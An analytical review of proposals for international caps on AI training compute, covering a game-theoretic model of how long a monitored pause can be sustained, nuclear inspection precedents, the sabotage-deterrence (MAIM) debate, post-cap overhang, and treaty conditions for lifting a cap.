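| Pause | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| Advance | T = 3.2, if the rival does not respond | R = 1.0 |

Gan derives these numbers from what a government might care about. The government values survival at 1 and full control over what follows at another 4, and expects to get half of that control if both countries pause or both race. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from the payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

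Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both held back. Monitoring can change this because a government that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own program. Restarting gives it 1.0, compared with 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. The violator then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

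### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Suppose that inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m findings per month. They then have a probability of 1 − e^(−mw) of discovering it within a response window of w months. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With a window of 12 months, the monthly detection rate m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a project and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within the window. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, because a 68% chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 give an expected payoff of 2.5, the same as complying.

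The governments must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each pays η for every unit of m, and Gan sets η at 27. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay for more than

m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.056

The two limits meet when 0.383/w = 0.056, which gives a window w of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth, and both governments would rather race. A longer window makes an agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a government that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too.

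### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

During the pause, the capability gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep adding chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that begins later in the pause therefore has the same models but more chips, so it catches up sooner.

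| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to the critical value of 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but paying for them would leave each government with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

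A fixed inspection standard would fail even earlier. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any secret project within a year, which is just fast enough on the first day. If a project begins in month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up with the leader more than a month before they found it. The treaty therefore has to require faster detection as the pause goes on.

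The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as 18.9 months. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* raises the related concern that the risk of somebody secretly developing superintelligence grows with the length of a pause. Gan argues instead that the other side has less and less time to respond, even if the chance of cheating in any given month stays constant.

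### What moves the date

The last month in which the governments could sustain the agreement depends heavily on the inputs. The table gives that month for variations on Gan's base case, each changing one assumption unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | Last month |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
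| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, up from 13% | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute, copies nothing and is six months behind | Never |
| Rivals are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |
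| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader would get 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts for the longest period the model can represent. The pause is scheduled to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 onward, a follower could not catch up before the restart.

Cooperation becomes more valuable if the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In the simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the assumed 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout then becomes less tempting, the governments can afford more monitoring, and the critical window falls to 5.4 months. Checking the safety programs would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than in the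 base case if that cost rose by no more than 27%.

The restart delay matters when choosing verification methods because each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Converting data centres to run only finished models makes it harder to cheat with declared chips, but it also lengthens the restart for the governments that do it, while a violator with a hidden site has nothing to convert back.

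A violation is hardest to answer when the rivals are nearly equal. If both countries have paused at exactly the same capability, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead, and monitoring can't prevent that. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would decide the outcome. If six months is enough, the agreement can't begin.

The base case probably overstates how long an agreement between the United States and China would last. China has about a ninth of America's compute, which would put it between the table's 27% and 42%, so the agreement would last 2.5 to 8 months.

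### An agreement that cannot start at once

The catastrophe risks in the game represent what governments believe, and they are lower than those in Gan's simulation. In the simulation, the risk is 2.3% if development resumes after a 36-month pause and 80% if countries race from the start. If governments believed those numbers, a government that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart, because joining the race would be too dangerous. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter the breakout.

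Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. After 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes credible, and the governments can then sustain the agreement until month 10.4. Something other than that threat would have to hold the agreement together for the first six months.

A lower level of danger causes the opposite problem. If full-speed development by one country carried a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race between the two countries would carry a 28% risk. The threat to restart would be credible from the first day, but the governments would gain less from the pause and would pay for less monitoring. The agreement would last only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

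### Limits on runs and limits on chips

Gan's base case resembles a cap that stops frontier training while chip factories keep running. The follower's compute doubles every six months, so by month 18.9 it has about nine times as much as at the start. If its compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide chip sales do, it would need about 29 months to reach that level.

A freeze on the stock of chips would stop the catch-up time from shrinking. The initial 12-month figure assumes that the follower adds chips during its breakout. Setting that growth to zero in Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, which stays constant for as long as the freeze lasts. The catch-up time for the follower at a third of the leader's speed, which starts at eight or nine months, would also stay above the critical window.

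Cutting the stock lengthens the window. The simpler formula for catch-up time, which assumes constant research speeds, gives a rough estimate of how much. The figures below are calculated from that formula, starting with a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lag, and Gan does not report them. Research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so halving capacity requires cutting compute to one quarter.

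| Follower's compute | Follower's research capacity | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | Doubled | 8.2 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 12 |
| One quarter | Halved | 16.4 |
| One sixteenth | One quarter | 21.2 |
| One hundredth | One tenth | 27.8 |

These large cuts bring modest gains because the follower in this example makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, which takes no compute in the model. Cuts slow a follower that relies on its own research much more. In Gan's model, the follower with the leader's compute and a six-month lag catches up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement. The same equations give 5.1 months if its stock of chips is frozen, and about 7.2 if it also scraps half of them. Halving the stock could therefore make an agreement possible between rivals who could not otherwise sustain one.

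Negotiators applied the same principle in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran gave up about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and 98% of its low-enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran rebuilt its capacity, and in early 2023 a Pentagon official put the time at about 12 days.

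A cut in chips lengthens the window only if the chips are gone, not hidden. Gan assumes that the follower can secretly run its entire normal research program. If it could hide only 1% of its compute, the other side would have more than two years to respond (the last row of the table), provided that copying still worked as well. Reducing the declared stock slows an open breakout that uses declared chips, but it does not slow a project on chips inspectors have not found.

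A cut also takes chips from the responding country. A cut to one quarter adds 4.4 months to catch-up time, but if it also delayed the responding country's restart by more than that, the time left to respond would shrink. Rebuilding data centres takes about four months at the fastest pace so far, so a country that had to rebuild could lose nearly all the added time.

Training methods can keep improving even if the chip stock is frozen, which Gan's model leaves out. A secret project that started with more efficient methods would catch up sooner, so the chip stock would have to shrink over time to keep the time left to respond constant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends a similar adjustment of compute thresholds.

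Governments could also let the stock of chips grow while making the new ones useless for a breakout. Under the hardwired pause, factories would produce only chips that are impractical for training. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, in which each country could destroy its rival's new chips if the deal broke down, either with remote kill switches or because the data centres stood in third countries. Both approaches would allow more AI services during a long pause than a freeze on all chips would.

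### How far to trust the dates

Gan does not claim to have evidence for the values that governments place on survival and control, and calls the dates conditional boundaries, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the result is more secure, because a later breakout catches up faster whatever the payoffs, as long as chips accumulate and capabilities do not improve. Doubling the dangerous period from 18 to 36 months barely changes the date, moving it to month 19.1.

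A more serious doubt is whether passing the paused leader is decisive for a follower, as it is in the game. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months does not stay ahead. The leader restarts with the chips it has accumulated and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to attack or extract concessions. If only the final outcome counts, this follower gains much less by cheating, and the 18.9-month limit no longer applies to it.

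Deterrence is also a weak standard for a technology that might cause a catastrophe. At the threshold, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both governments spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, which would cost each government 5.2 for an agreement worth 1.5. These last figures are calculated from Gan's formulas. A cap meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or a way to ensure that a secret project has too few chips to succeed.

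The game also assumes that every finding is true. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects that somebody has to decide whether an anomaly in the compute accounts is a mistake or a sign of a covert project. The response window shrinks while they decide.

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) uses game theory to study false alarms in nuclear inspections. In one example, each inspection misses an ongoing violation 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Each false alarm harms the inspected party, even if it has done nothing wrong. With the example's payoffs, no number of inspections is enough to make it comply, because more inspections also mean more false alarms. In Gan's game, by contrast, more monitoring always strengthens deterrence, and the only drawback is its cost. The game leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which could make governments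 unwilling to accept even the monitoring they can afford.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It covers a single round of decisions, but governments that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by breaking it. Monitoring may also become cheaper during the pause, which would offset some of the effect of the growth in chips.

### Timely detection of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a similar window. It estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb.

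| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds and unused fuel containing these materials | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium or thorium | 3–12 months |

These deliberately cautious estimates assume that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes, and has finished the rest of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that detection should take about as long as conversion, but questions whether the IAEA meets this standard in practice.

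Experts have also disagreed about how much speed matters. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a wide range of opinion and reported that many member states were more interested in assurance that nobody had diverted material than in deterrence through early detection. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Gan's calculation shows which quantities matter, but one of them is how strongly a given chance of detection deters a state, and half a century of nuclear inspections has not produced a reliable way to measure that.

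Gan and *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) both count a violation as deterred when the violator expects to gain less from it than from complying. The models differ in how they value a late discovery. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish "critical time" games, which inspectors win only if they find the violation within a fixed period, from "playing for time" games, in which every day of delay matters. Gan's game belongs to the first group. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) belongs to the second and makes the inspector's loss proportional to the delay.

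The second approach may suit AI better where a lead becomes more dangerous gradually. Finding a project a month after it has passed the frontier would still help if the other countries could stop it from going further. An agreement would then lose value gradually as chips accumulated.

Nuclear conversion times have hardly changed in twenty years because they depend mainly on chemistry and metalworking. Avenhaus and Krieger cite values from 2002 of seven days for plutonium metal and up to a year for low-enriched uranium, which are almost the same as the agency's current ones. By contrast, catch-up time in Gan's base case falls by more than half in two years.

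The IAEA may accept slower detection in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, so a good record leads to lighter inspection. Under an AI pause that lets chips accumulate, even two countries with perfect records would need stricter inspection every year, which would be hard to explain to a government that has kept its word. The parties could reduce this friction by agreeing on the increases before the pause begins. Inspections don't always have to be a surprise. In *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the inspector announces a strategy in advance and commits to it, and in several of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, the inspector can publish the whole schedule without losing anything. A treaty could likewise include a published schedule under which inspections become stricter as the declared stock of chips grows and stay the same if the stock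 does.

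## Whether a cap makes sabotage or attack more likely

In Gan's game, a government that discovers a breakout responds by restarting its own development. It could instead attack the rival's project, with covert sabotage or missiles. It might even attack on suspicion, if it thought waiting for proof would give the rival a permanent lead. A cap can make such attacks more or less tempting.

### Why a state may prefer to fight early

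War is costly, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may still fail, which the political scientist James Fearon described in 1995, is a commitment problem. A state that is gaining power can promise to treat its rival generously later, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it can still win.

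Robert Powell developed this argument in 2006 and found that large, rapid shifts in power are the most dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states compete for influence worth 100 a year over ten years, and that the declining state would win half of it by fighting now. If waiting a year would reduce its share by 40 points, it would lose 40 in each of the nine remaining years, or 360 in total. The rising state could not make up for that loss, because the most it could give up in the first year is its own half, worth 50. If waiting would reduce the declining state's share by only 4 points, it would lose 36, which is less than 50, so a bargain is possible.

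Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added in 2014 that the rising state often chooses to become stronger, for example by building a weapon. Its rival gains by attacking only if the expected shift in power would hurt it more than the attack would. If that is true and the rival is sure to notice the weapons program, the threat of attack deters the rising state and nobody fights. If the rival can't reliably detect a program, the rising state may try to build the weapon in secret, or the rival may attack a program that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

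A simple rule combines these conditions. A government gains by striking if

q × s × L > K

Here q is the probability that the rival is making a bid for dominance, L is what the government would lose if the bid succeeded, s is the share of that loss a strike would prevent, and K is what the government would lose by striking, including through retaliation. If L is 100, K is 20 and a strike would prevent half the loss, the government strikes when it is more than 40% sure that the rival is making a bid.

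Fearon doubts that AI would make L as large as many people fear. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not give any state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a complex operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys or other delivery systems. A state with nuclear weapons would therefore remain safe from invasion. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so an exaggerated fear could still start a war.

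### The proposal to deter through sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed basing deterrence on this fear. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it build superintelligence alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). To make it less volatile, they want governments to say what would provoke them, escalate in steps from covert interference to open attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection.

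*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result in a game between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage when the game is played only once. Competition intensifies when the model includes powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike.

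Critics' first objection is that MAIM has no clear red line. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the red line in nuclear deterrence is a nuclear attack, which nobody can mistake. MAIM's main red line is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is far too late, because the step from permitted work to a decisive advantage might be very short. A state could also approach the line gradually, so that no single advance seems to justify an attack. MIRI also finds MAIM circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspection, but a government needs inspection to know when to carry out the threat.

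In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. Governments could clarify their limits in talks, or through small acts of sabotage if talks failed. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. Ambiguity may well deter a government that wants to avoid trouble, but it is less reassuring here because a government may mistake a small act of sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

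Governments may also fail to see how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that chips and data centres reveal little about new methods, and that DeepSeek's progress in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Development is even harder to follow when it is spread over many laboratories and sites. A government might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real one. Each side might then strike because it expects the other to. More spying might not help, because the spies could also steal methods and speed up the race.

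MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. A developer can return to a saved version of its model, and an attack would be unlikely to reach every machine. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state which gives in to the threat loses its program, just as it would if the attack succeeded, so it may see little reason to give in. To make the threat frightening enough, a government would have to threaten more than AI projects, which would greatly increase the danger of war.

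Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that delay has some value even if the rival carries on. They have a point about the source of the danger, since intelligence services would spy on foreign laboratories and prepare attacks in any case. But a published doctrine of sabotage could make governments more willing to use it.

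In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He thinks it 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a wider war. These are one researcher's judgements, but even someone who takes MAIM seriously can expect it to fail more often than it works.

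Other researchers would rather make states less afraid of attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive sabotage, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. MAIM's supporters want governments to avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites a Cold War precedent, the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

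### How a cap could reduce the danger

MIRI concludes that deterrence should use earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres. A compute cap is one such line, but some caps would be too low to give a government time to act. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and a training run at the lower levels can finish in days. A government could not enforce a cap that low through sabotage, so its red line would have to be the large unmonitored groups of chips that Scher and colleagues would ban.

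A cap that binds both countries also reduces the shift in power that makes an early attack attractive. While both comply with a full pause in capability research, neither gains on the other, so they have only secret progress to fear. If the cap covers only training runs, one country could still gain on the other through better methods. In the example based on Powell's argument, a bargain becomes impossible if the declining state's share falls by more than about 5.5 points a year, so halving a 40-point shift would not be enough to make one possible.

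This benefit extends to countries outside the agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it could neither disrupt the leaders nor steal their models. It would have less reason to attack if both leaders had stopped.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues against slowing down because the greatest danger lies in the long, uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. A faster and more transparent race would shorten that period, whereas a cap would prolong it. If a three-year race carried a 3% chance of attack each year, or 8.7% in total, a ten-year cap would have to cut the yearly chance to 0.9% to be equally safe. Inspections might achieve this, but a cap without them could well make an attack more likely. In the same collection, Miles Brundage sees the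 speed of the race as a danger in itself because it makes developers neglect safety and security. Racing governments also have strong reasons for secrecy, so the transparent race Kreps describes may be hard to achieve.

Inspections make false alarms rarer, which can make a strike more likely unless the rival is also deterred from violating the cap. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of attempting a breakout each year, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80% of years with an attempt and 10% of years without one. An alarm is then correct only 14% of the time, too rarely to justify a strike under the 40% rule. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, an alarm is correct 62% of the time, and the government would strike. But if knowing this makes the rival ten times less likely to attempt a breakout, an alarm is again correct only 14% of the time, and alarms are about ten times rarer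 than at the start. The dangerous period comes early, when the government already trusts its alarms but nobody knows yet whether the cap is deterring violations.

### When a cap could provoke an attack

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) into phases, including one in which a single country is about to reach it. A rival is probably most tempted to strike during that phase. Announcing a cap could bring it closer if developers rush to finish large training runs before the deadline. The cap does the least to calm the rival at this stage, because the rival cannot yet send in inspectors and may fear that the agreement will make its disadvantage permanent.

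When the cap enters into force, governments exchange lists of their data centres, which could serve as lists of targets. The largest sites are already hard to hide, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, so the lists would mostly reveal smaller sites and the layout of large ones. Doubts about whether chips were hidden before the agreement are also greatest at this stage. Fear of a surprise should decline as inspectors learn what normal activity looks like.

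Any violation that inspectors report can become a reason to attack. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Iran's nuclear program shows how closely an attack can follow a reported violation. No state is known to have attacked Iran's enrichment plants while both Iran and the United States were keeping to the 2015 agreement. In June 2025, Israel began bombing nuclear sites a day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States joined later that month. Israel had prepared its attack long before, so the finding was probably not the cause. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, which left the attackers less able to see what remained of the program.

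Reductions strengthen the fear of being overtaken. A country that has cut its compute has less left to respond to a breakout, and a violator could attack what remains before revealing its own project. If an attack can disable two sites, a country with ten loses a fifth of its capacity to respond, while a country with two loses all of it. The danger is therefore greatest at the lowest limits. Spreading the permitted chips over more sites would reduce it but require more inspections.

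A cap best prevents ordinary progress from shifting the balance of power during a long hold. But if chips accumulate, governments have less time to respond to a violation, and one that no longer has time to restart may see an attack as its only option. A government may also prefer to attack if it considers a renewed race too dangerous. Gan's threat to restart would not deter a violator in that case, but a threat of sabotage could, because it aims to stop the violator without joining the race. Agreed powers to disable each other's chips, as in Plan A, would carry less risk of surprise than a secret plan to attack.

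As methods improve during the hold, a run below the cap may come to look threatening. Governments would then have to agree on a lower red line or tolerate runs they fear.

### Evidence from tabletop exercises

MIRI's essay on MAIM describes its author's experience with two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. This slowed both projects but stopped neither, and the author had never seen AI development halted, even by open attacks. The sides reached a fairly stable balance, which counts against the view that any sabotage must lead to war. The author acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in a game do not face the consequences of a real attack.

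RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, playing senior members of the US National Security Council, had to advise the president on how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that they needed above all to know who was responsible. The same question would arise under a cap if a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis and that governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them. These are reasons to agree in advance how to investigate a suspected violation, and to give inspectors their own sources of information.

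None of these exercises tested how states behave under a limit on AI. A direct test would give some teams a cap with inspectors and others no cap and no inspectors, show all of them the same ambiguous signs of a secret project, and compare how often each group attacked.

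## Raising or ending the cap

While a cap is in force, developers may keep buying chips and finding better methods that they can't use in large training runs. If the cap then ends suddenly, they can use all of these at once. The size of this overhang depends mainly on what the cap left unrestricted.

### Unused chips and unused methods

Suppose a developer's stock of chips grows 2.2-fold a year and a cap keeps its largest training run at the same size for three years. When the cap ends, the developer has 2.2³, or about 10.6, times as much compute as when it began. The chips were serving customers or running experiments, but the developer can quickly move many of them to training. Without a cap, the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, so a 10.6-fold jump is about a year and a half of normal growth in a single run.

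Better training methods that went unused under the cap multiply the increase from chips. Lifland uses the term "software overhang" for the buildup of such methods when a rule delays training runs but not research. If research makes training three times as efficient each year, training becomes 27 times as efficient after three years. Combined with the chips, that increases effective compute about 290-fold.

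The two factors arrive together only if the cap is low. Under a cap at the frontier, developers keep training models of the old size with the newest methods, so the gains from research arrive gradually and only the gains from more chips arrive suddenly when the cap is lifted. Under a complete halt, or a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, nobody can use the new methods at frontier scale until the restriction is lifted.

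The table shows the jump after a three-year halt to frontier training. For restricted research, it uses an informal estimate by MIRI's Aaron Scher that a credible ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The last column converts the jump into years of uncapped progress, assuming effective compute would grow about fifteenfold a year. All the figures are calculated from these assumptions.

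| What continues during the halt | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Jump in effective compute | Years of uncapped progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip buying and research | 10.6 | 27 | 290 | 2.1 |
| Chip buying, with research restricted | 10.6 | 1.4–2.8 | 15–30 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Research, with chips frozen | 1 | 27 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.4–2.8 | 1.4–2.8 | 0.1–0.4 |

Restricting research shrinks the jump about as much as freezing the stock of chips does, but either measure alone still leaves about a year of progress to arrive at once. Lifland's second reason to slow research is that China could steal the unused methods, or they could spread in other ways.

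### Whether developers would catch up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and only if developers can then get back to roughly where they would have been. It compares two simple models of this catch-up. In one, developers who stop can return at once to an underlying curve of what is possible. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause permanently delays progress by two years. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two but does not know where. In the table's first row, developers recover about two of the three lost years.

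Several feedback loops make a full catch-up unlikely. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had completed a 10^27 run the year before. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A cap weakens all of these effects. If investors lost interest and the developer's chip stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would have 3.4 times as many chips after three years, instead of 10.6 times as many.

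How much this matters depends on the cap. Most proposed caps would let companies continue selling access to their existing models, so they would keep much of their revenue and their reason to buy chips. Catch-up would be less complete after a cap that also shrank the chip stock.

People who fear an overhang argue that delayed, sudden progress is worse than steady progress. AI Impacts largely shares this concern and, like Calero, thinks time for safety research is most valuable when models are close to being dangerous. Steady progress also gives governments and auditors practice. A developer that increased its training compute 290-fold at once might pass through the most informative stages in a single training run.

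Gan gives a case in which the catch-up makes a pause safer. In the model, a lab pauses for 12 months at the start of an 18-month dangerous period, learns nothing about safety, and resumes with the chips it has gained. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, because the lab then spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability. But Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally risky however fast it comes. Anyone worried about an overhang would reject that assumption, and Gan acknowledges that if it is wrong, a fast catch-up could add risk.

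AI Impacts doubts that a good historical comparison exists, since it would need a technology with an input that kept growing while some outside event stopped its use.

The choice of model also affects who loses from a pause. A leader that stops regains its lead after restarting if developers return to an underlying curve, but not if they resume at the old rate. The two common objections to a cap, that it creates a dangerous overhang and that it permanently gives away the American lead, therefore rest on opposite assumptions, so they can both be partly true but not both fully true.

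### What could end a cap

Negotiators who want to set criteria for ending a cap will find little to copy in existing treaties. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses are for a state that wants to leave before then. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

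Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four standards. Finke considers accuracy the most important, meaning that a condition is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies spend heavily on satisfying its wording. The second is sovereignty, or how much freedom a state keeps to act on its own judgement. The third is verifiability, meaning that there is no doubt about whether the condition has been met, and the fourth is precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked before. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

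| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Measured preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Individual withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

A fixed term is easy to verify, but reaching its end date is not evidence of safety. The parties care about preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, but nobody has settled on how to measure it. One option is to pay people to attack a model's safeguards. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent about 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so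 a cap tied to the first result would have risen too soon.

Stricter measures might require developers to prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements, or to list every concept that contributes to a model's output. Many developers think such proofs are infeasible, and researchers have not agreed on a test for whether such a list is complete.

An expert council could weigh evidence that no fixed test anticipates. Finke treats this as one way of judging preparedness and does not grade it separately. Governments could easily verify a council's vote, but they would have to accept its judgement on matters where they may disagree, such as how much weight to give unemployment compared with extinction. They might find it easier to let the council rule on a list of specific technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, but it would be hard to choose problems whose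 solution would make AI safe enough. The Montreal Protocol is a weaker precedent, in which expert panels advise and governments decide.

A condition based on incidents would be easier to manipulate. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause more. A year with few incidents involving capped models would also be little evidence of how safe stronger models would be. The "high" grade for verifiability seems generous, since people may dispute whether the AI, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

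Finke recommends a cap that lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone layer, and they agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke would impose the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

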